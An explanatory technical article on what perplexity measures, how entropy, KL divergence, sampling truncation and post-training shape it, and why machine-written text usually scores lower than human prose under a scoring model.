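# Why machine-written text scores lower perplexity than human prose, and what perplexity measures

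## What perplexity is and how it is computed

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words before it. Perplexity is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words that actually appear. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the term to Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) credits the measure to a 1977 paper by Jelinek and colleagues.

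Perplexity is normally used to compare models. When several models are given the same unseen text, the one with the lowest perplexity predicts it best. Perplexity can also be used to compare texts under a single model. Text written by language models usually has lower perplexity than human prose, and programs that try to detect machine writing use this difference. More recently, researchers have computed the perplexity of the reasoning that models write out before they answer a question.

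### From probabilities to a score

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four tokens. Raw scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, the program runs it through the model and records the probability of the token already at each position.

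Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. But the product shrinks with every added token, so long texts would nearly always look less likely than short ones, and an average is more useful. Call minus the natural logarithm of a token's probability its surprise, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 carries no surprise, one with probability 0.5 carries 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 carries 4.6. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on:

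log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is the average surprise per token. Perplexity gives the same information on a scale that is easier to picture. According to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a perplexity of k corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among k equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token in the text had probability 1.

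The numbers below are made up for the sentence "The capybara studied black holes." Each word counts as one token. The first pair of columns is for the sentence with no text before it, and the second is for the same sentence after a prompt that asks for a line about a capybara who is an astrophysicist.

| Token | Probability, no prompt | Surprise (nats) | Probability, with prompt | Surprise (nats) |
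|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| capybara | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| studied | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| black | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| holes | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| . | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Without the prompt, the surprises add up to about 24.6 nats. Averaged over six tokens, that is a log-perplexity of 4.11, or a perplexity of about 61. With the prompt, the total is 7.7 nats, the log-perplexity is 1.28, and the perplexity is 3.6. Much of the difference comes from one rare word. Raising the probability of "capybara" alone from 0.0001 to 0.5 lowers the perplexity from 61 to about 15.

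The capybara example comes from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, in which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences on this subject. They used a different model, Falcon, to score the reply without the request. The score was 2.20, well above their averages for both human and machine text, so anyone judging by that number alone would have taken the reply for human writing. (They call the figure a perplexity, but by their formulas it is presumably a log-perplexity, which would make the perplexity about 9.) Omitting the prompt hinders detection with ordinary requests too. In the experiments of *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024), every detector did better when it had the prompt as well as the text, by at least 0.1 in AUC, a measure of sorting accuracy on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.

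### One text, many perplexities

Even without a prompt, perplexity depends on how much text precedes each token. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that can take in 1,024 tokens at a time. When a long test text is cut into separate blocks of that length, the tokens at the start of each block have almost nothing before them, and the perplexity is 19.64. Overlapping the blocks by half lowers it to 16.53 for the same model and text.

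Changing the model changes the perplexity much more. Three very simple models, all built from the same 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal, were scored on the same 1.5 million words of that newspaper. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignores context, 170 for the one that uses one preceding word, and 109 for the one that uses two. An essay therefore has a perplexity only relative to a particular model.

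Perplexity scores from different models are also hard to compare because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign a page the same total surprise, 2,400 nats. If one splits the page into 800 tokens, its average is 3.0 nats per token and its perplexity is about 20. If the other splits it into 1,000 tokens, its average is 2.4 nats and its perplexity is about 11. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The problem doesn't arise when one model scores all the texts, though the choice of model still matters.

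### Entropy, KL divergence and the two routes to a low score

To explain why one writer's text scores lower than another's, we can also treat a writer, whether a person or a program, as a set of probabilities for the next word in each context. We call the writer's probabilities w and the scoring model's r.

The writer's entropy, H(w), is the average surprise of the writer's text to a scorer whose probabilities match w exactly. Even this scorer cannot predict every word, because the writer has choices to make. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. The entropy is 2 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). It would be 3 bits if all eight horses had equal chances.

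Suppose the chances are the uneven ones but the scorer gives every horse 1/8. Its surprise is 3 bits whichever horse wins, while a scorer using the true chances would average 2. The extra bit is the KL divergence from writer to scorer, KL(w||r), which is the additional average surprise that results when the scorer's probabilities differ from the writer's. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the horses are equally matched and the scorer uses the uneven odds, its average surprise is 4.25 bits against an entropy of 3, a divergence of 1.25 bits.

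In both races the scorer's average surprise is the entropy plus the divergence, and this holds generally. For any token x, −ln r(x) equals −ln w(x) plus ln(w(x)/r(x)). Average over the tokens the writer produces, and the first part becomes the entropy while the rest becomes the KL divergence. With both quantities taken per token:

expected log-perplexity = H(w) + KL(w||r)

By the cross-entropy identity, a model's expected cross-entropy on a writer's text is the sum of the writer's entropy and the KL divergence of the model from the writer. KL divergence is never negative, so no model can score below the writer's entropy on average. A single short text can score well above or below the sum. Long texts score closer to it, although the theorem that guarantees this assumes a kind of statistical regularity that, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, natural language lacks.

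A text can therefore score low because its writer is repetitive, making much the same choices in similar contexts, or because its writer resembles the scorer. These cases can't be told apart from the score alone. If a monotonous writer has an entropy of 1.0 nats per token and the scorer's poor predictions add 1.5, the average is 2.5. A varied writer with an entropy of 2.3 has the same average if the scorer predicts almost perfectly, adding only 0.2. Both texts have a perplexity of about 12. When the writer is a model, its entropy can be computed separately, because its whole distribution is available at every step. *Token Buncher* (2025) notes that perplexity, by contrast, uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear. Nobody has the distribution of a human writer, so for human prose only the sum of the entropy and the scorer's error can be measured.

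The identity also explains the capybara example. GPT-4 wrote the text with the prompt in its context, but Falcon scored it without the prompt, so their probabilities were bound to differ. A missing prompt adds to the KL term even when the same model writes and scores the text.

Training a model to predict human text does not by itself make machine text score lower perplexity than human prose. Hans and colleagues find it reasonable that models give their own output low scores, because training minimises log-perplexity. This is a common explanation, but training minimises log-perplexity on the training collection, which is mostly human text. The better it succeeds, the smaller the divergence from human writers to the model. If the divergence reached zero, the model's probabilities would be the human ones, and plain samples from the model would have the same expected perplexity as human prose.

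### Base models, post-training and reasoning traces

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most models that people use have gone through further training, called post-training. This includes instruction tuning, which continues next-token training on example requests paired with good responses, and preference training, which uses judgements about which of several responses is better.

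It can also include reinforcement learning, in which the model makes complete attempts at a task and training raises the probability of attempts that earn a reward. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines outcome-based reinforcement learning as the kind in which the reward depends only on the attempt's final token, the answer. The text a model writes before the answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

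Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) created DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by applying this training directly to a base model, as described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout that puts the reasoning before the answer, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. Accuracy on a competition-level mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning traces had "poor readability and language mixing", sometimes with English and Chinese in the same response.

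Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that a model's language can drift arbitrarily far from human language when the model is rewarded only for correct answers, while training on a fixed set of example texts keeps the distance finite. The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible, but how far a given model drifts has to be measured.

### Model-likeness, human naturalness and readability

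Researchers have drawn different conclusions from low perplexity. The most cautious is model-likeness, meaning that the text is close to what the scoring model, or models like it, would write. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) relies on this reading when it scores a trained model's responses with the base model, given the question, and takes a low value to mean that the base model was likely to produce that response. This reading carries little risk of error because it nearly restates the definition of perplexity, but it does not identify the author. After "1, 2, 3," the continuation "4, 5, 6" scores low whether a person or a model wrote it.

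A bolder conclusion is that the text is natural in the human sense, or close to what people would write in the same situation. *Are These Even Words?* (2025), which evaluates speech generators, treats perplexity as a gauge of how natural a sequence appears under a model, because the model has learned from real speech. By contrast, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* associates higher perplexity with human stylistic creativity. Both use the scoring model as a stand-in for people, so the reliability of both approaches depends on how closely the model matches human language use.

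Measuring drift directly would require the probabilities of human language itself, which Sullivan and Koller treat as fixed but impossible to compute in practice. They define drift as KL(human||model), the extra surprisal of human text when the model's probabilities replace the human ones. Scoring a model's traces with a human-like scorer involves the opposite direction, KL(model||human), and the two can differ greatly. For example, a model that answers everything with one of five idiomatic sentences has drifted far by their definition, because it almost never produces most of what people write. A human-like scorer would still give all five sentences low perplexity.

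Readability is how well a reader can follow a text, so it depends on the reader. A child could understand the capybara sentence, though it had a perplexity of 61 without its prompt. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the house style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". That phrasing is typical of a model and would be strange from a person, but a programmer will understand it. They also observe that bilingual people switch languages mid-conversation, so a trace that mixes English and Chinese may be natural to some people, while a reader who knows only one of the languages may be unable to follow it.

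An extreme example is a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from a test by the evaluation organisation METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." and several stray quotation marks. Hardly anyone could follow it. GPT-5 may well have given those tokens high probabilities, since it produced them, and the fragment would then have low perplexity under GPT-5. Its perplexity would presumably be high under a base model trained on ordinary prose, which would give the same tokens low probabilities.

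## How the way text is sampled creates the gap

A model can score both its own writing and a person's. If q denotes the model's probabilities and p the human writer's, then by the cross-entropy identity the model's average log loss is H(q) nats per token on its own samples and H(p) + KL(p||q) on human text. Machine text scores lower only if H(q) is the smaller of the two, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

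In the eight-horse race, real results can score higher or lower than results drawn from the model's own odds. Suppose the model uses the uneven odds. As before, results drawn from those odds average 2 bits per race. If the horses are in fact equally matched, real results average 4.25 bits, so the drawn results score much lower, as machine-written text does compared with human prose. But if the favourite, which the model gives a chance of 1/2, always wins, real results average only 1 bit, which is lower than the average for the model's own draws.

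Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated when its entropy equals its log loss on human text. Such a model has no perplexity gap between its own text and human text, but it can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives each horse in an eight-horse race a 1/8 chance of winning has a log loss of 3 bits on both its own samples and real results, whatever the horses' true chances. Calibration means only that the model's uncertainty is right on average. If a model's probabilities are too even, human text has lower perplexity than the model's own text, and if they are too lopsided, human text has higher perplexity.

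### What the equipartition result says

On average, a model's text has lower perplexity under that model than under any other, because scoring it with a different model adds a KL term. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) derives a version of this theorem for toy models that draw every token independently, and treats it as the intuition behind perplexity-based detection. But the theorem doesn't establish that machine text scores lower than human prose, because it compares different models' scores on the same text, not one model's scores on different texts.

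Mudireddy and colleagues' main result covers realistic models, in which each token depends on all the earlier ones. A sampled token may be more or less surprising than the entropy of the model's distribution at that step, but its average surprise equals that entropy, whatever came before. Over a long text the differences average out, so the log-perplexity converges to the average entropy across its steps. The proof assumes only that non-zero token probabilities stay above some floor, such as one in ten billion. They call the result an asymptotic equipartition property, after a classical theorem of information theory.

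A model that samples from its full distribution almost never writes its most probable text. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, illustrate this with 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only about 0.08%. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less likely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is over 53%. The average negative log-probability per flip is 0.36 nats for all heads and about 0.61 for a typical sequence. The second figure is the coin's entropy, and as the number of flips grows, nearly every sequence the coin produces has an average close to it.

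Mudireddy and colleagues tested the result on GPT-2 and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most likely candidates. The generated texts' log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy in every case, even when very long outputs became repetitive and ungrammatical.

The result constrains the log-perplexity of a model's own texts but not of human texts, which the experiments found both above and below the average entropy. An article from *Harper's Magazine* had a log-perplexity under Llama several standard deviations above the average entropy along that article, and so did a text from ChatGPT. Part of that difference probably comes from the method, since cutting the distribution to a hundred candidates lowers the entropy, while a writer's unusual word still counts as very surprising. An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, which Llama had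 memorised, fell below the average entropy. That average was just 0.11 bits per token, and the excerpt's log-perplexity was lower still, which puts its perplexity below 1.08.

### Base models overshoot

Memorised books are a special case. For ordinary prose, Braverman, Chen and colleagues, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), were the first to compare a base model's entropy with its log loss. They found that the entropy was higher. They had four models continue human text by plain sampling, which draws from the full distribution at every step, and then averaged the surprise at the 700th word over more than 500 generated texts.

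For GPT-2, human text had a perplexity of 23.7, while the model's own text reached 61.2. Perplexity was also higher on the model's own text for another transformer, the same kind of neural network as GPT-2 (34.7, against 28.1 for human text), and for two recurrent networks, an older design (49.4 against 29.8, and 93.1 against 58.3). The human figure for GPT-2 is a little uncertain because OpenAI had not published its test data, so Braverman and colleagues used several New York Times articles instead. The true figure would have to be more than twice as high to reverse the result.

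A model can drift this way and still predict very well. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that reproduces human language perfectly, except that at every step of a T-token text it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to words picked uniformly at random. Suppose T is 1,000, the vocabulary is 50,000 tokens and human text has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token. Human text never makes this switch, so the flaw adds at most about 0.001 nats per token to the model's log loss on it. But 63% of the model's own texts switch before they end, and across all its texts an average of 37% of tokens are random words, which add 10.8 nats each. The model's own text averages about 5.6 nats per token, more than twice the figure for human text.

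The flaw barely shows in ordinary testing because the model predicts each word of a human text from the human words before it. When the model writes, it predicts each word from text it has already produced, including any mistakes. Braverman and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mismatch between entropy and log loss. For a fixed error per token, this bound grows with the square root of the text's length.

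Cao and colleagues checked whether this goes away in larger models. They tested 19 base models, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, from four families: Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, and Pythia, an open family whose training data is public. The three datasets were Wikipedia passages, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. For each model and dataset, they used 5,000 examples. In each one, they gave the model 128 tokens of human text (after the writing prompt or programming problem, where there was one) and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They recorded the model's average entropy at every step and compared it with the model's log loss on the human continuations.

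As the human texts went on, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy rose. By the later steps, every model family had a clearly higher log loss on its own text than on human text, so the gap on these datasets was the opposite of the one that detectors use.

Increasing model size did very little to reduce calibration error on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating this error, the difference between average entropy and average log loss, to model size. An exponent of −1 would mean that a model ten times larger has a tenth of the error, and an exponent of 0 would mean that size makes no difference. For the two prose datasets, the exponent was around 0 in the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and around −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The corresponding exponents for code were around −0.2 and −0.35. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a model ten billion times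 larger if the exponent is −0.10, and about a thousand times larger if it is −0.33.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of rare words, in which a program memorises the frequencies of m training tokens, writes by drawing from them, and fails whenever it draws a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the token ranked i falls as 1/i^α, the chance of drawing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). In ordinary prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely changes that chance, because new rare words appear about as fast as the old ones become common. The measured α was 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for code, which gives predicted exponents of 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33. These are near the fitted values, though the researchers acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish a law. They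 also suspect that the newer model families do better because of a late training stage on cleaner and less varied text, but they could not check this because only Pythia's training details are public.

In Cao and colleagues' sample Wikipedia continuations by Qwen2.5-14B, excerpts averaging about 2.5 nats per token read like encyclopedia prose with some odd facts. Excerpts at around 5 nats are incoherent, and one at 7.6 is mostly broken web code. At the low end, an excerpt at 0.55 nats is a numbered list of tropical storms, and one at 0.07 describes an episode of *The Office*. The researchers say that low-entropy excerpts like these either repeat themselves or copy the training data.

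### Truncation lowers the score

Most programs avoid plain sampling, partly because of this drift. The standard remedy is truncated sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A related method, lowering the temperature, divides the model's raw scores by a number below 1 before converting them to probabilities, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer without removing any.

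Take a model that always gives its four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Different samplers can draw from it, and the unmodified model can score whatever they produce:

| Sampler | Chance of drawing each token | Log-perplexity (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tokens | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.03 | 2.81 |
| Top two only | 0.71, 0.29, 0, 0 | 0.77 | 2.16 |
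| Temperature 0.5 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Always the likeliest | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.51 | 1.67 |

Sampling only from the model's top two tokens lowers the entropy of the sampling distribution from 1.03 to 0.61 nats. This distribution now differs from the model's, which adds a KL term of 0.16 nats. The sum is 0.77 nats, well below the original score of 1.03, even though the model is unchanged.

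Truncation cannot raise the average surprise at any given position in any model, because every discarded token is at least as surprising as every token that remains. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, proves a similar result for collision entropy, which measures how unlikely two independent draws are to produce the same token. Top-k and top-p sampling strictly lower collision entropy whenever they remove any tokens. If 100 tokens are equally likely, keeping only 20 lowers it by 2.3 bits.

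So even a perfect model can produce a gap. If people also chose among the four tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the model would match human language exactly, and human text would have a perplexity of 2.81. Text from the top-two sampler would score 2.16, because the sampler never picks the two least likely tokens, which people sometimes use.

Each token the sampler chooses also affects later ones, because it becomes part of their context. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured the total effect on the large version of GPT-2. They gave it the openings of web pages, generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each sampling method, and had the same model score them. Their results predate today's models by several years, but are still among the clearest evidence that changing only the sampler can move perplexity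 above or below that of human text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
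| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search keeps several partial continuations at once and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Like greedy choice, it produces text that is almost entirely predictable to the model, and much of that text is a phrase repeated over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition raises the probability of the next one, so a loop is hard to escape when the sampler favours likely tokens.

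The middle of the table matters more for detection, since few people publish text that repeats itself in loops. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens gives a perplexity just over half that of human text, with repetition below 1%. Adding a temperature of 0.7, a common combination when the experiment was done, lowers it to 3.48. But the setting matters as much as the method. Top-p sampling at 0.95 and top-k sampling at 640 also truncate, yet they remove most of plain sampling's excess perplexity and leave the text only slightly more surprising than human prose. Holtzman and colleagues treated a perplexity close to that of human text as a target for a good sampler, and top-p sampling, which they introduced, came closest.

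The score of 22.73 for plain sampling agrees with the overshoot that Braverman and colleagues found, though their figure for GPT-2 was much higher, at 61.2. They measured perplexity at the 700th word, while Holtzman and colleagues averaged over passages of at most 200 tokens, so the upward drift probably explains some of the difference. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together receive too much probability.

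### Why people avoid the most probable words

Human text in these experiments seldom goes more than a few likely words without a less likely, more informative one. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is an intrinsic property of human language. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that speakers avoid stating the obvious. A listener would learn very little from a sentence made up only of expected words. Holtzman and colleagues also doubt that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective would solve the problem, because such models must "favor the lowest common denominator".

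Grice's maxims may well explain why human language has as much entropy as it does, but they aren't needed to explain why human text differs from the most probable text. The biased coin almost never lands heads 20 times in a row, even though that is its most probable sequence. Likewise, a writer with real choices will usually produce something other than the most probable text, and so will a model under plain sampling. The charge of favouring the lowest common denominator fits greedy choice and beam search much better than the training objective. GPT-2 and the much larger base models that Cao and colleagues tested were trained on that objective, and under plain sampling their text had higher perplexity than human text.

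Text can also score low without loops or a small vocabulary, if each word is predictable from the words before it. Srivastava took the next-token probabilities of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model at 200 points in four books and lowered the temperature to 0.1. At a typical point, two independent draws then produced the same token about 90% of the time, so the next token was nearly certain. But that token differed from point to point, and the probabilities pooled over all 200 points were spread as widely as if about 50 tokens had been equally likely.

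A sampler designed to get low perplexity can do so without producing anything worth reading. Diffusion language models generate text by refining many positions together instead of writing from left to right, and researchers often grade them by the perplexity of their output under another model. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) criticizes this practice by comparing trained diffusion models with simple, untrained samplers that produce ungrammatical word lists or periodic loops. The simple samplers match or beat the trained models on both perplexity and a basic measure of word variety.

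### Changing the model instead of the sampler

So far, the unmodified model has done the scoring. If a sharper version of the model does both the writing and the scoring, the perplexity of its own text falls and that of human text rises. In the four-token example, if people choose with the original probabilities, the model's text and human text both have a perplexity of 2.81 at temperature 1. When the model writes and scores at a temperature of 0.5, its own text drops to 1.74, while human text rises to 3.43 because the model now gives even lower probabilities to the less likely tokens that people use.

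Cao and colleagues found this trade-off in real models. Each time they lowered the temperature, going from 1 to 0.8 in steps, entropy fell and log loss on human text rose. The base models started with too much entropy, so a small reduction brought them closer to calibration. Entropy and log loss matched at similar temperatures for small and large models, as one would expect if both drift at similar rates.

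Instruction tuning had the same effect. It reduced entropy, in line with other evidence on post-training, and raised log loss. In the largest models, entropy fell below log loss, so their own writing is more predictable to them than human writing. This gap, which the base models lacked, appears even when the models sample from their full distribution, without truncation.

This result comes from fewer models than the base-model finding. Pythia has no instruction-tuned version. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error rather than reduce it, and Cao and colleagues suspect a tokenizer configuration fault because other users had reported problems with these models. That leaves Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, and the effect varied with size differently across model families. The companies also tuned their models with their own data and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate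 which part of the tuning lowered the entropy.

Stopping the drift doesn't strictly require truncation or tuning. Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power, then rescaling, makes a model's entropy match its log loss without worsening its predictions of human text. Nobody can do this exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Braverman's group also tried a version that needs less computation. It looks one word ahead and adjusts each candidate's probability according to how uncertain the following word would be. In one of the recurrent networks, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure looking further ahead could calibrate a model in a feasible number of steps, if another model could learn to predict the future entropy of a partial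 text. They describe their procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token.

Ahmed and Singh have since built a usable sampler on this idea, called EPIC. It estimates how uncertain the next several steps would be after each likely token and adjusts that token's probability to match. Mathematical bounds let it skip most of the vocabulary. The strength of the adjustment comes from fitting the model to reference text, which can be human writing or the output of a larger model. Their guarantee covers only short stretches that follow human-written openings, so it doesn't rule out drift over a long generated text. In their tests, though, EPIC's entropy stayed closer to that of the data than the usual truncation methods' did. If the reference text is human and the match holds, the model's samples will on average be about as surprising to it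 as human prose. If the reference text comes from a larger model, the target is that model's level of predictability instead.

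## Why post-trained models find one another's text predictable

Most machine-written text people encounter comes from post-trained models, and a different model usually scores it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-4 or Claude, so outsiders have to score text from those models with another model. An explanation of low perplexity therefore has to cover both why the first model's choices vary so little and why the second model gives those choices high probability.

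### How post-training concentrates probability

A base model can continue all the kinds of text in its training data. After a question, it gives some probability to an answer, but also to a second question, a joke or a forum signature. In the examples used for instruction tuning, a helpful answer always follows the question, usually in a similar tone and layout. To predict those examples well, the model must shift probability from other continuations to such answers, so its entropy falls towards that of the examples.

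Preference training can narrow the choice further, even among good responses. In the standard version, a reward r(y) scores each response y. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the new model to the model before this stage. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a model has four equally likely ways to open a reply, so the entropy of its choice is 1.39 nats. Raters consistently prefer one opening, so it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If β is 0.5, the preferred opening's probability rises to 71% and the entropy falls to 0.92 nats. If β is 0.2, the figures are 98% and 0.12 nats. The raters may consider all four openings acceptable, but a weak penalty turns a consistent preference into near certainty. Entropy can also rise if the reward favours responses that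 the model rarely gave before, because this can make the probabilities more even.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers can narrow the range of methods a model uses, even when every correct answer earns the same reward. It reinforces only the attempts the model makes, so a common method that works receives more reinforcement than an equally good rare one and becomes even more common.

### Measuring the branching factor

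Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing directly. They define a model's branching factor as the exponential of its average entropy per token. If H is the total entropy of an output of N tokens, given the prompt:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

Like perplexity, it can be read as a number of equally likely options, and it roughly equals the perplexity expected when a model scores its own text. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9 and calculated entropy from the truncated probabilities. Because the tokens kept hold at least 90% of the probability, scoring the same text with the full distribution adds at most 0.11 nats per token, raising perplexity by no more than about 11%.

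They drew 50 outputs per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and ran further tests on Qwen3 and on OLMo 2, a family with public training checkpoints. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories, writing with a list of banned words, and continuing strings of random tokens. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its previous value. At the start of an output, it could fall from about 12 (2.5 nats per token) to 1.2 (0.2 nats). In the Llama models, post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

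With so few plausible tokens left, the choice of sampler matters less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions by switching from a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to plain sampling. The Llama 3 70B base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the post-trained version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that large instruction-tuned models can predict their own text better than human text, even when they generate it without truncation.

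The difference between base and post-trained models can also nearly disappear. On the same exam questions, at the lower temperature and with truncation, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the post-trained version, presumably because the sampler had already removed most of the base model's extra choices.

The training stage that lowers the branching factor most differs between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor on stories by 42.3%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another public set of checkpoints, instruction tuning lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning on a learned reward then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects judgements on the model's latest outputs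 lowered it less.

The branching factor usually fell as an output went on, in both base and post-trained models. Cao and colleagues instead found that base models' entropy rose as they wrote. The sampler may well explain the disagreement, since Cao's group used plain sampling, and truncation at 0.9 removes many of the odd tokens that start the upward drift. Yang and colleagues also replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued, so part of the decline comes from a model conditioning on its own words rather than from post-training.

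They suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards narrow kinds of text that the base model can already produce. To test this, they had the Llama 3 70B base model write, with a small post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reach a similar conclusion about the meaning of responses. In their experiments, instruction-tuning data could reveal and amplify a model's tendency to give similar responses but could not introduce it, and prompting alone produced the same collapse into similar responses in base models.

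### Why another model gives this text a low score

The branching factor depends only on the writer's entropy, H(w). When a different model, r, scores the text, the expected log-perplexity is H(w) + KL(w||r), so even a very repetitive writer's text can have high perplexity if r puts most of its probability on other continuations.

The scorer is again a base model that gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The table shows its average surprise for three writers.

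| Writer | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Log-perplexity (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who chooses with the scorer's probabilities | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Model that always picks the first token | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Model that always picks the fourth token | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The model that always picks the first token gets a lower perplexity than the person, although it diverges more from the scorer. Machine text can therefore score lower even when the scorer resembles the machine writer no more closely than it resembles people. This happens when the writer concentrates on words to which the scorer assigns high probability, because the fall in entropy then outweighs the added divergence.

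The gap widens if the scorer has gone through similar post-training. If it now gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, its average surprisal drops to 0.11 nats on text from the model that always picks the first token and rises to 1.35 nats on the person's text.

This helps explain why the output of much later chat models can be predictable to GPT-2, a base model from 2019. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports an average GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, in 200 samples from M4, a collection of both. Yet gzip, which shrinks files by finding repeated strings, compressed the machine text slightly less, to 58.7% of its original size, against 54.1% for the human text. The machine text was therefore more predictable in context without being more repetitive on the surface, much like the low-temperature text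 in Srivastava's experiment.

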